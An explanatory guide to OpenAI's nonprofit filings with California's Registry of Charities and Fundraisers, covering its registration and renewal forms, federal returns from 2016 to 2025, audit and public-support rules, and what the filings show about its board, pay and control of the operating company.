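# OpenAI's Filings with California's Charity Registry: How to Find, Read and Check Them

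## What OpenAI must file in California and where to find it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a charity organized as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, with its offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. Since 2019 the nonprofit has controlled an operating company that builds and sells the AI systems and takes money from investors. On 28 October 2025, a restructuring called the recapitalization turned the operating company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received an equity stake in the PBC and kept control of it.

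A charity's directors may use its assets only for its charitable purpose, a duty called a charitable trust. Because a charity has no owners or shareholders who can sue when directors breach that duty, the state's Attorney General enforces it. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites two California decisions for this: *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), on the dedication of a charity's assets to its purposes, and a 1999 appeal ruling on the Attorney General's power and duty to see that the charity respects that dedication. The petitioners were arguing a case against OpenAI, but this part of their brief is ordinary doctrine, and the dispute is over how it applies.

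To enforce the duty, the Attorney General needs to know which charities exist and what they hold. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act) therefore requires charities to register and to report every year. The Attorney General keeps the register through the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers, which appears on OpenAI's older papers under its former name, the Registry of Charitable Trusts.

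The Act covers a charity chartered in Delaware if it does business or holds charitable property in California. The California Attorney General's *Initial Registration (Paper)* gives a broad list of what counts as doing business in the state: keeping an office, having officers or employees who work there, holding board meetings, and running programmes. OpenAI easily meets the test. Its registration form gives an address in Mountain View, California, for itself and for all its listed directors and officers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI signed over the recapitalization, also names OpenAI as one of the out-of-state nonprofits that the Act covers.

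### Registering, then renewing every year

A charity's first filing is its registration form, Form CT-1. California's *Government Code section 12585* requires the charity to file it under oath within 30 days of first receiving property. The charity lists its directors and officers, describes its main activity and gives the date it first received assets. It attaches its founding documents, its bylaws, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) letter recognising its tax exemption, and its application for that exemption, usually IRS Form 1023. The fee is now $50. The California Attorney General's *Text of Proposed Regulations* gives a charity up to 90 days after filing to send any documents it did not have when it filed.

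After that, the charity renews its registration each year with Form RRF-1, which contains a few financial totals and some yes-or-no questions. It also submits a copy of Form 990, the yearly federal information return of a tax-exempt organisation. The California Attorney General's *Annual Registration Renewal* instructs charities to remove every page of Schedule B, the schedule of contributors, from that copy, so the Registry's version should not list OpenAI's donors.

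The renewal is due four months and fifteen days after the end of the accounting year. OpenAI's year ends on 31 December, so its date is 15 May, or 15 November if the IRS has granted an extension. The Registry honours federal extensions but wants the charity to file with the IRS first and then send the state a complete package. OpenAI has used the extra time in at least two years. Chris Clark, its chief operating officer and secretary, signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021), the return for 2020, on 15 November 2021. The 

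OpenAI Foundation's *Form 990* for 2024 is dated 17 November 2025, the Monday after its Saturday deadline. A given year's RRF-1 is therefore unlikely to appear before the last weeks of the following year.

The fee depends on the charity's own total revenue, not the operating company's sales, and runs from $25 for revenue under $50,000 to $1,200 for revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's fee would be $25 for 2022, $400 for 2023 and $100 for 2024, based on the revenue figures in *Openai Inc*, a page where the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica collects the charity's federal returns.

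A charity that files late risks late fees, penalties and the loss of its California tax exemption. The Registry can also mark its registration delinquent, suspended or revoked, which means the charity is not in good standing and may not operate or solicit in California. A charity does not lose good standing as soon as a report is late. Under the California Attorney General's published definitions, a report is "Due" from four and a half months after the year's end and "Past Due" from eleven and a half months, and a registered charity with either label is still in good standing.

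Two recent changes make it harder to judge whether a filing is late. The California Attorney General automatically extended every renewal deadline that fell between 7 January 2025 and 31 August 2026 to 31 August 2026. For the 2025 accounts, a charity with a federal extension had until mid-November 2026 to file, and the label "Past Due" cannot be applied before 15 December. If OpenAI's renewal for 2025 is missing from the public record in early December 2026, that is not evidence of default, especially since the Registry warns that filings made in November take longer to process.

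### The "Form CT-2"

The Attorney General's current list for renewals has the RRF-1, the federal returns, a treasurer's report for small charities (CT-TR-1) and a report for certain charities with heavy fundraising (CT-694). It does not include Form CT-2, which some descriptions of OpenAI's filings mention, and no CT-2 from OpenAI has surfaced.

The term "CT-2" doesn't fit the rules in force when OpenAI registered, either. The CT-1 that OpenAI filed in 2017, on a template dated June 2007, says that registered charities must file the RRF-1 each year and, above a low financial threshold, the federal return. It is unclear what "CT-2" may have meant in an older generation of forms. A writer who says OpenAI filed a CT-2 probably means the CT-1 or the RRF-1, and the date of the document should show which.

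### Looking up the record

The Registry Search Tool is the official source. According to the California Attorney General's *Charities*, the public can use it to see each charity's registration and renewal forms, federal returns, other required documents, and correspondence to and from the Registry. Because OpenAI's name changed in 2025, its state registration number (0253793) and federal employer number (81-0861541) identify it better than its name does. Newer registration numbers begin with CT, while some older ones have only digits, so it is worth trying the number with and without CT.

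To find the filings, readers can open the entity's record from the search results, go to its registrations and select the registration number. Renewals filed through the new online service, which opened on 25 August 2026, appear under the Renewals tab. Older papers, carried over from the previous search tool, are under Documents or Correspondence. The Registry changed its statuses at the same time, replacing "Current" with "Registered" and adding a separate label for whether the yearly reports are up to date. An older article that calls OpenAI's registration "Current" may well be consistent with a new search result that shows "Registered".

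The California Attorney General also posts a list, updated twice a month, of charities barred from operating or soliciting. If the list and the search tool differ, the search tool takes precedence. Neither includes everything a charity has submitted, because the Registry makes a filing public only after processing and accepting it, and a charity may ask the Registry to keep a document confidential.

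Two unofficial collections are easier to use. ProPublica has the federal returns for 2016 to 2024, with the main figures extracted. It has none of the state forms and may be missing an amended return. The writer Gwern Branwen's website has copies of several federal returns, the 2017 registration and the California filing for 2020, which is the only RRF-1 known to circulate outside the Registry. Public copies don't establish which other years the Registry displays or what status it now gives OpenAI, so finding out requires a live search.

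From 2027, filings will consist of data entered online rather than scans of typed forms with stamps and cover letters. The California Attorney General's *Registry of Charities and Fundraisers Online Filing Service* (2026) announces rules, approved on 13 October 2026, that move filing online, most of which take effect on 1 January 2027. In the Attorney General's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the Department of Justice argued that mandatory online filing would spare staff from handling paper and prevent avoidable errors.

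### The registration of 2017

The scan of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) shows that OpenAI filed it late. OpenAI entered 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets, so the 30-day limit ended on 6 February 2016. The cover letter, from the San Francisco law firm Adler & Colvin, gives the same January date as the day the corporation qualified to do business in California. The law firm dated its letter 24 August 2017, and the Attorney General's office stamped the form as received on 28 August 2017, 569 days after the limit.

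OpenAI's own entries show the delay but not the reason for it. Waiting for the federal exemption does not explain all of it, because OpenAI applied on 1 September 2016 and the IRS issued its letter on 3 November 2016, almost ten months before the registration reached Sacramento. The California Attorney General also now lets a charity register while it waits for that letter. A late registrant may have to file the renewals it missed and pay the fees on them, and the law allows penalties. No public document so far shows that OpenAI paid a penalty or that the Registry sought one. The Registry's correspondence would be the place to look for evidence of either.

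Four people appear on the form:

- Christopher Clark, president and director
- Jonathan Levy, secretary and treasurer
- Elon Musk, director
- Sam Altman, director

The federal return for 2017 lists another director, Holden Karnofsky. The two lists don't necessarily conflict, because a Form 990 covers everyone who served at any time in the year, while a CT-1 lists the board at the time of registration. Readers also need the dates of appointment to work out who was on the board on a particular day.

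The lawyers sent the form with the Delaware certificate of incorporation, the bylaws, the IRS letter and a cheque for $25, which was the fee at the time. The printed instructions also call for Form 1023, the application to the IRS, but the cover letter does not list it. It may have been sent later, so the cover letter alone does not prove that the registration was incomplete.

In the box for its primary activity, OpenAI described research to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, quoted those words to the Attorney General as the express purpose for which OpenAI had registered, and cited the Registry's search tool. The quotation is accurate, but it comes from a description of activities. OpenAI's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which is worded differently. Anyone who relies on the phrase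 should name the document it comes from.

### The renewal for 2020

The RRF-1 for 2020 has two parts. In Part A, OpenAI reported total revenue of $3,481,784, total expenses of $12,990,543 and total assets of $21,376,567. These figures cover only the nonprofit and match ProPublica's extract of the federal return to the dollar.

The state revenue figure gives no independent support to the federal figure it matches, because the California Attorney General tells charities to copy total revenue from Form 990, Part I, line 12. Comparing the two is still a useful check that the documents belong to the same year and the same version of the accounts. If the figures had differed, the first things to suspect would have been an amended return or a copying error.

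Part B is the part of the state form that adds to the federal return. It has nine questions, and a charity that answers yes to any of them may have to attach an explanation, as OpenAI did in 2020. Most of the questions have a counterpart on the federal return, but the federal version is often narrower.

| Subject of the Part B question | Nearest item on the Form 990 |
|---|---|
| Any contract, loan, lease or other financial dealing with an officer, director or trustee, or with a business in which one has a financial interest | Schedule L, with dollar thresholds for many dealings |
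| Theft, embezzlement, diversion or misuse of charitable property | A question limited to "significant" diversions |
| Use of the charity's funds to pay a penalty, fine or judgment | No general question |
| Use of a commercial fundraiser, fundraising counsel or commercial coventurer | Questions on professional fundraising, above a threshold |
| Government funding | A total for government grants |
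| A charity raffle | Questions on gaming income, above a threshold |
| A vehicle donation programme | Questions on donated vehicles |
| An independent audit | A question on audited accounts |
| Restricted net assets held alongside negative unrestricted net assets | No question, but the balance sheet gives both figures |

The first row matters most for OpenAI because its directors and officers have had interests in other technology companies, and a transaction too small for the federal schedule can still require a "yes" answer in California. The third row is the clearest addition to the federal return, since someone who reads only that return could miss a fine.

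The last row applies to charities whose unrestricted funds have run out. Such a charity may be tempted to spend money that donors gave for a particular purpose, so the California Attorney General requires it to explain how it is meeting its charitable trust duties and to supply proof of insurance. Readers can check the answer by comparing lines 27 and 28 of the balance sheet in the full Form 990, which show unrestricted and restricted funds separately. ProPublica's summary gives only total net assets, which were $21,263,438 at the end of 2020.

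## Reading the money: assets, income and grants from 2016 to 2025

The Forms 990 give much of the detail behind the RRF-1's totals for every year since 2016. The nonprofit began as a research laboratory funded by donations. In 2019 it transferred most of its work to a partnership. It then made grants from a modest bank balance while the company it controlled grew enormously. The table's figures are in dollars and come from ProPublica's published extracts.

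| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Total assets, 31 December | Net assets, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13,807,074 | 11,237,676 | 2,662,055 | 2,569,398 |
| 2017 | 33,228,665 | 28,668,228 | 10,488,224 | 7,129,835 |
| 2018 | 49,968,631 | 51,549,009 | 25,926,281 | 2,172,385 |
| 2019 | 31,932,729 | 3,332,917 | 31,040,138 | 30,772,197 |
| 2020 | 3,481,784 | 12,990,543 | 21,376,567 | 21,263,438 |
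| 2021 | 11,728 | 1,389,564 | 19,976,363 | 19,885,602 |
| 2022 | 44,485 | 1,294,149 | 18,795,584 | 18,635,938 |
| 2023 | 5,363,248 | 2,866,846 | 22,678,253 | 21,132,340 |
| 2024 | 691,271 | 7,775,308 | 14,665,036 | 14,048,303 |

Readers can check the table by adding each year's revenue to net assets at the start of the year and subtracting expenses, which should give net assets at the end. This works to the dollar in every year except 2018, when the result is $5,549,457 but OpenAI reported $2,172,385. The $3,377,072 gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because Part XI of Form 990 has lines for changes in net assets that aren't counted as revenue or expenses, such as corrections to earlier years. Filers explain any miscellaneous changes on Schedule O. ProPublica's extract omits Part XI, so finding the reason requires the full 2018 return.

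### From laboratory to grant-maker

Donors gave $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017 and $49.9 million in 2018, which was nearly all of the nonprofit's revenue. OpenAI spent the money almost as fast as it arrived. Between 2017 and 2018 its expenses rose by $23 million while its wage bill fell slightly. Computing is the most likely cause of the increase, though the extract doesn't list it separately. At the end of 2018 the nonprofit owed $23.8 million, and its net assets would have covered about fifteen days of spending at that year's rate.

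In 2019 donors gave another $33.6 million, but expenses fell to $3.3 million. OpenAI had moved staff and assets into OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, which then paid for most of the research. OpenAI confirmed the contribution of assets in a note on Schedule O of its 2020 Form 990. The nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020 and one in 2024.

The extract for 2019 has two odd entries: "other salaries and wages" of minus $1,264,221 and "other revenue" of minus $2,647,271. Payroll costs can't be negative, so OpenAI must have subtracted some credit from the salaries figure.

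The 2020 return suggests that the credit was a reimbursement from the partnership. On Schedule R, OpenAI reported that the partnership had reimbursed the nonprofit $3,887,133 for shared staff and facilities. That is more than the nonprofit's entire revenue for the year, so OpenAI cannot have booked all of it as revenue and probably deducted it from expenses. The wage figures support this, since five staff members received $790,603 from the nonprofit in 2020 but the line for staff wages is only $363,861. If OpenAI did the same in 2019, reimbursements larger than the remaining payroll would have pushed the line below zero. This is an inference from the following year's return and could be checked against Schedule R for 2019. There is no similar clue to the negative revenue, although it may be connected with how OpenAI accounted for its interest in the partnership.

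Revenue then fell sharply, to $11,728 in 2021 and $44,485 in 2022. These figures are easy to misread because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but customers paid the operating company, whose sales do not belong on the nonprofit's return. Most of the nonprofit's revenue in both years was investment income. Gifts came to $3,066 in 2021 and $1,611 in 2022.

Donations recovered to $5.0 million in 2023, then fell to $4,433 in 2024. Donors gave about $138 million over the nine years, 94% of it before 2020.

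Total assets fell to $14.7 million at the end of 2024 because the nonprofit gave away $7,610,333 that year and took in less than a tenth of that. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 22 grants on Schedule I. Fourteen of them, worth $4,927,000, were "Superalignment" research grants, from a programme on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received the largest of these, at $950,000 each. Another $1 million went to Meridian Prime for an AI safety fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. In all, about 82% of the grant money went to safety research. Turnio PBC, the one recipient that was not a charity, received $500,000 for work on language models in education, health and economics. The circulating copy of the return prints the grant list twice, so adding up every page doubles the total.

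The earlier drop, in 2020, came mainly from a $10 million grant to UBI Charitable, for which the return lists no purpose beyond "Support". OpenAI also gave about $250,000 to other groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Black Girls Code. In both 2020 and 2024, the nonprofit gave away about a third of the assets it held at the start of the year.

### How the accounts treated the operating company

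Investors valued the operating company at $157 billion in October 2024. The nonprofit that controlled it reported total assets of less than one ten-thousandth of that amount at the end of the year.

Almost all of those assets were cash. The 2024 balance sheet lists $14,088,973 in cash, $233,142 in intangible assets and $342,921 in "other assets". The lines for publicly traded securities, other securities and program-related investments are all zero. The parts of Schedule D where a charity must itemise investments worth 5% or more of its total assets are blank. If the balance sheet included the interest in the operating company at all, it was under intangible or other assets, so its book value was at most $576,063.

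This treatment began in 2019, the partnership's first year. The opening column of the 2020 balance sheet, which gives the position at the end of 2019, shows empty investment lines and $1,120,453 in "other assets".

Schedule R gives the only description of what the nonprofit owned. In the 2024 return, OpenAI wrote that it had a "small investment interest" in the capped-profit entities, received in exchange for the assets it first contributed. It also had a right to all profits above the caps on what investors and employees could receive. The newsletter article *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* explains that the 2019 structure limited investors to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI reported that the entities had allocated it no income or loss in 2024, and it left blank the columns for its share of their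 income and assets and its percentage of ownership.

The most likely explanation for the $14.7 million is that Form 990 follows the charity's own books, which generally start from an asset's cost rather than its market price. By 2019 the nonprofit had mostly produced research, which accounting rules generally treat as an expense when the money is spent, so little of it had a book value to carry into the partnership. A balance sheet has no separate line for control of a company. The right to profits above the caps had paid nothing so far and would pay only if the company became extremely profitable.

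OpenAI did not state in its 2020 or 2024 return whether it carried the interest at cost, at cost minus losses, or not at all. If it exchanged assets for an interest that it then carried at zero, its net assets had to fall by the book value of those assets. The unexplained $3.4 million reduction in 2018 and the negative revenue of $2.6 million in 2019 could each reflect that drop. The notes to the nonprofit's financial statements should give the accounting policy, but Form 990 does not include them.

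A claim that OpenAI's charity "had $14.7 million" in 2024 is therefore accurate about its reported assets and close to what it could have spent, but it does not indicate the value of the charity's interest in the company.

### The return for 2025

The recapitalization replaced that interest with ordinary shares, which have a price. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Bret Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's equity at about $130 billion on the day the deal closed. The stake was 26% of the PBC, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

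The New York Times described the nonprofit's return for 2025 on 1 December 2026. The return has not yet appeared in the public collections, so the figures here come from press accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports equity of about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares of $26.8 billion on 31 December 2025, and grants of about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, gives the same totals and attributes them to the foundation's latest tax filing. The two accounts may share a source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are correct.

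The $167 billion combines the equity the nonprofit owns with the value of the rights. The rights probably correspond to the additional ownership that Taylor said the nonprofit would receive if the PBC reached a valuation milestone, so their value depends on an estimate of whether and when that happens. The value of what the nonprofit already held is $140.2 billion.

When the return appears, three entries will repay a close look:

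- **The balance-sheet line for the stake.** If OpenAI listed it as a program-related investment, it is treating the shares as a means of carrying out its charitable purpose. If it used the line for other securities, it is treating them as an ordinary investment.
- **The route by which the $167 billion entered the accounts.** OpenAI may have booked some or all of it as revenue, or recorded it in Part XI as another change in net assets. The choice also affects the state renewal fee, which depends on revenue.
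- **The source of the grant money.** The nonprofit began 2025 with $14.7 million in total assets and reportedly made grants of $41 million. Unless it had promised much of that money without yet paying it, at least $26 million in cash must have come from somewhere. The revenue page and Schedule R should help show whether the operating company supplied it.

### Was $41 million too little?

Grants of $41 million are about 0.025% of $167 billion, but this compares twelve months of grants with an asset that the nonprofit had held in that form for only 65 days. The grants were about 2.8 times the $14.7 million with which the nonprofit began the year.

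The year 2026 is a fairer test. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported in March that the foundation aimed to spend $1 billion that year. TMTPost reported that by early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. A full $1 billion would be 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

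People usually compare such figures with the 5% rule for private foundations, the category that covers most charities funded by one family or company. For each year, a private foundation must distribute roughly 5% of the average market value of the assets it doesn't use directly for its charitable work, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. Grants count when the foundation pays them, and some of its own charitable spending and administrative costs count too.

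Applied to $167 billion for a full year, the rule would require about $8.35 billion. For 2025, a foundation would count the new stake only for the 65 days it held it, which lowers the requirement to about $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. The planned $1 billion would fall short of even that amount. Both figures assume that the whole stake counts as an investment. A foundation could argue that shares in a company with a charitable mission are a program-related investment, which the rule excludes, but that argument is hard to sustain for an asset with such large commercial value.

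None of this applies to OpenAI, which is a public charity and so has no minimum payout. Some commentators speculated that the nonprofit had become a private foundation after the recapitalization, but the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains how and why it remains a public charity in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The new name doesn't affect its status, since many public charities call themselves foundations.

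Schedule A contains the public support test, which a charity passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support, while gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. For 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported public support of $7,693,730 out of total support of $8,868,826, or 86.75%. For 2016 to 2020, the figure was 69.1%, after OpenAI excluded $41.0 million from large donors.

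OpenAI excluded nothing for 2020 to 2024, when the 2% limit was about $177,000 per donor. If that entry is right, the $5.0 million received in 2023 came largely from public bodies, other public charities or many smaller donors.

The test measures income and ignores wealth, so a charity with a stake worth $140 billion can pass it with $7.7 million in gifts. Dividends and interest count towards total support but not public support, so another $14.2 million of them in the same five years would have taken the ratio from 86.75% to below a third. A charity that misses the one-third mark can still qualify with 10% public support if other facts show that it is publicly supported. Profits from selling shares don't count towards either figure. The nonprofit could therefore sell stock to pay for its grants without harming its ratio, but a large dividend could push the ratio below a third. Passing the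 test for 2024 also secures public charity status for 2025, so the next returns matter more than the last one for whether the nonprofit keeps that status.

Private foundation status would also limit the nonprofit's shareholding. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, and the nonprofit received 26%. Unless an exception applied, it would have to reduce its holding, which could weaken the control that the recapitalization was meant to preserve. Aprill examines the consequences of reclassification and also raises concerns about some rules that apply to both public charities and private foundations.

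In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, nonprofit advocates warn that the consequences will reach far beyond OpenAI, and the article raises the possibility of a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. According to the Chronicle's summary, OpenAI's position is that the foundation can give more as the company succeeds because it keeps its equity and control.

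That is a real argument for patience, since the nonprofit misses any later growth in shares it sells early. But a charity could make the same argument every year, and public charity status sets no date by which giving must begin. The filings can show how much the nonprofit gives, but whether waiting serves the public better depends on the future value of the shares and how urgent the work is.

### When California requires an audit

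California Government Code section 12586 requires a registered charity to have an independent accountant audit its financial statements for any year in which its gross revenue reaches $2 million. That total excludes government grants and contracts for which the funding body already requires an accounting. The charity must make the audited statements available to the Attorney General and the public within nine months after the year ends.

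Based on the revenue figures in the table, OpenAI met the threshold from 2016 to 2020 and in 2023, but not in 2021, 2022 or 2024. The operating company's size does not affect this test, so the rule did not require an audit of the charity in 2022, even though the charity controlled the company that made ChatGPT.

The federal returns for 2020 and 2024 fit this pattern. For 2020, OpenAI reported that it had no separate audit but was included in a consolidated audit, which covers a group of related organisations. For 2024, it reported neither kind of audit and said that an accountant had compiled or reviewed its statements, which involves much less checking than an audit. The year to examine is 2023, when the threshold applied again after a two-year gap. OpenAI's answers are in Part IV, line 12, and Part XII, line 2, of that year's return.

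The law very probably required an audit for 2025 too, since the nonprofit could hardly have made $41 million in grants without taking in more than $2 million. If so, the audited statements should have been available by 30 September 2026, and they would be the best source for how OpenAI valued its shares and its rights to more shares.

No audited accounts of the nonprofit have been found in the public copies of its filings. The Registry may not have them, because the Attorney General's list of renewal documents does not include audited statements. ProPublica collects audits only of charities that spent at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year, and OpenAI reported no federally required audit in 2020 or 2024.

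The direct way to get OpenAI's financial statements is to ask OpenAI for them. Its 2020 return described its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements as "available upon request". By the 2024 return, OpenAI had changed the answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law." California law requires OpenAI to make the financial statements available for any year in which its revenue reached $2 million.

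## Reading what the filings say about control, the board and the mission

The nonprofit's accounts record its control of the operating company at almost no value. To see what that control consisted of, a reader needs the founding documents that OpenAI sent with its 2017 registration and the written parts of the yearly returns. The certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, states the corporation's purpose and what may happen to its property. The bylaws, in force from 4 January 2016, set the rules for running the corporation and cannot override the certificate.

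### The certificate and the bylaws

Article Third of the certificate restricts the nonprofit to charitable and educational purposes and states its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article also commits OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" give the directors wide discretion, so the clause does not require OpenAI to publish everything it builds.

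Article Fifth irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to those purposes. The directors can amend the certificate, but the Attorney General can still require them to use property received under the old wording for the original purposes. The article also bars directors, officers and other private persons from benefiting from the nonprofit's income or assets, although the nonprofit can pay people reasonably for their work. If the nonprofit closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government body for a public purpose.

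These restrictions don't prevent the nonprofit from owning a business or exchanging one asset for another at a fair price, but they also cover whatever it receives in exchange. When the nonprofit's profit rights became shares in 2025, the same dedication applied to the shares.

The certificate and the bylaws conflict on whether the corporation has members, who play the part in a nonprofit that shareholders play in a company. Article Seventh of the certificate provides that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws make the directors the members, and OpenAI has followed the bylaws in its returns. Delaware law generally requires a corporation without stock to have members, which may be why the lawyers added the provision to the bylaws. Either way, no outside group elects the board. The directors, acting as members, choose and remove directors and amend the bylaws.

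The membership rule also lets a majority act faster. Directors must all agree in writing to act without a meeting, but members need only the signatures of a majority and don't have to give notice. On a board of six, four people could therefore remove the other two by signing a document. OpenAI's board had six directors on 17 November 2023, when a majority removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. The 2016 bylaws would have allowed that without a meeting.

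The 2016 bylaws cap the board at seven, but OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of 2022, so it had apparently amended the bylaws by then. It has also changed the certificate, at least to update the nonprofit's name. A writer who quotes either document from the 2017 registration should give its date and not present it as current.

The bylaws are fairly permissive about conflicts of interest. A deal with a director, or with a company in which a director has a financial interest, can stand if the disinterested directors approved it knowing the facts. It can also stand without that approval if it was fair to the nonprofit at the time.

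### Control of the operating company

A charity that joins a venture with a taxable business must state on Form 990 whether it followed a written policy to protect its tax exemption. On Schedule O for 2021, OpenAI wrote that it had no such policy for its partnership but had taken "extensive steps". It controlled the partnership through the general partner, which had the power to manage the business, and kept the partnership out of activities that would endanger the exemption. It required the partnership agreement to put the nonprofit's exempt purposes ahead of maximising the other participants' profits. Contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would accept, or on terms more favourable to the nonprofit.

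Readers can check only part of this from the filings.

| OpenAI's statement | Evidence in the filings | Documents that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the partnership through the general partner | Schedule R places the general partner under the nonprofit and the partnership under the general partner | The general partner's operating agreement |
| Exempt purposes come before profit | None beyond the statement | The partnership agreement |
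| The partnership stays out of activities that endanger the exemption | The nonprofit still files as a tax-exempt charity | Board minutes recording what the nonprofit blocked |
| Dealings are at arm's length | Amounts for some years, with OpenAI's own label for how it valued them | The leases and an independent valuation |

OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for 2021, shows the chain of control running from the nonprofit to OpenAI GP LLC, then to the partnership, OpenAI LP, and then to a subsidiary, OpenAI LLC. By 2024 OpenAI was listing 13 related entities, including companies in Ireland, Japan and Singapore, and OpenAI GP LLC still linked the nonprofit to the rest.

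Schedule R lists no ownership percentages or outside investors, so it shows control but not ownership. The main form offers one clue about ownership. For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered that it had no "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, although it described itself as controlling its for-profit companies. For a partnership, that section defines control as owning more than half of the profits or capital. Both statements can be true if the nonprofit ran the partnerships through the general partner while owning half or less of them. They are harder to reconcile for OpenAI LLC, which OpenAI listed as a corporation directly under OpenAI GP LLC, because the test for corporations also counts voting power.

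The arm's-length claim is the hardest to test. OpenAI reported sharing $3,593,788 worth of facilities or other assets with the partnership in 2021 and leasing it $3,752,097 worth in 2022. It gave "FMV", or fair market value, as the basis for both figures but provided no lease or appraisal. For 2024 it reported shared facilities, services and reimbursements but gave no amounts, perhaps because they fell below the reporting threshold.

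OpenAI has also changed how it describes the safeguards. In its filing for 2022, it extended the safeguard on activities to cover anything "contrary to the Organization's exempt purpose". In its filing for 2023, it dropped that safeguard and described a structure that keeps the companies' activities from flowing through to the nonprofit. Tax law generally treats a partner as carrying on the partnership's business, so such a structure protects the nonprofit's tax exemption, but it does not restrict what the companies do.

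In its 2023 and 2024 returns, OpenAI answered "Yes" to the question about a written policy but explained on Schedule O that it had none. It may have answered "Yes" because the question also covers other steps to protect the exemption, but a reader who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had a written policy.

The state renewal for 2020 is another source on these dealings, because OpenAI attached an explanation covering its directors and the partnership. The federal return for the same year gives two amounts to look for in that explanation: the partnership's reimbursement of $3,887,133, and $200,000 that the nonprofit paid to a director, Shivon Zilis, according to ProPublica's extract. OpenAI probably attached a similar explanation for 2022, because the circulating PDF of that year's return has bookmarks for an RRF-1 and a page of statements, though the file ends before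 those pages.

Critics have said that formal control meant little. In a second letter to the Attorney General that March, Public Citizen (2024) argued that the for-profit affiliate effectively controlled the nonprofit. The filings aren't enough to refute this, because they show who had the legal power to direct the company but not who used it. The events of November 2023 give each side some support. The directors had enough power to remove Altman as chief executive, but twelve days later he was back in the job, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

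### The board from year to year

Form 990 gives the number of voting directors on the last day of the year and how many of them the charity considers independent.

| 31 December | Voting directors | Independent | Not independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 2024 | 9 | 8 | Altman |

OpenAI reported how many directors were in each group but not their names. The names in the last column are inferred from those directors' work for the operating company.

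For earlier years, ProPublica's extracts give only the full-year lists, which can overstate the board's size. They show three directors in 2016: Altman, Elon Musk and Chris Clark. Musk resigned in February 2018, and Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley first appear that year. The extracts for several years give Sutskever's title as "Research Dir.", which could refer to his job, a seat on the board or both.

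The list can differ greatly from the year-end board. The 2023 return names 13 people, but only D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers were directors on 31 December. Schedule O gives the dates. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd left between February and May, which reduced the board from nine to six. Altman and Brockman left in November. Sutskever, McCauley and Helen Toner followed on 29 November, the same day Taylor and Summers joined.

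Those dates are not completely reliable. OpenAI gave 19 November as Altman's last day as director and chief executive, but the board had announced his removal on 17 November. The return also omits Mira Murati, whom the board named interim chief executive that day, and lists only her successor, Emmett Shear. Board minutes or announcements from the time are better evidence when the exact day matters.

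### Directors' pay and independence

In 2024 the nonprofit paid its eight outside directors nothing, but related organisations paid all of them. OpenAI reported these amounts:

- Summers: $143,702
- D'Angelo, Taylor and Susan Desmond-Hellmann: $140,000 each
- Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo: $127,500 each
- Paul Nakasone: $99,030
- Zico Kolter: $53,494

The total was $971,226. Nakasone and Kolter probably received less because they joined later in the year. At the five hours a week that OpenAI reported, $140,000 is about $540 an hour. A reader who looked only at the column for the nonprofit's own payments would think the directors were volunteers. Some had been until then. D'Angelo, for example, appears in every return from 2018 to 2023 with no pay from either source.

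OpenAI counted all eight as independent, as the Form 990 definition allows. Under the Internal Revenue Service's instructions, a director is independent if four things were true throughout the year:

- Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee.
- The director received no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving on the board.
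- Neither the director nor a family member had a dealing with the charity that belongs on Schedule L.
- Neither had a dealing of that kind with a related organisation.

Under the exception for board pay, a director who receives $140,000 for serving on the board still counts as independent, but one who receives $15,000 for consulting does not. OpenAI did not state what the related organisations paid the directors for, so the reader has to assume it was board service. The 2022 count of six independent directors out of nine depends on the same assumption, because the six must include Zilis and Hurd, who each received $75,000 from related organisations that year.

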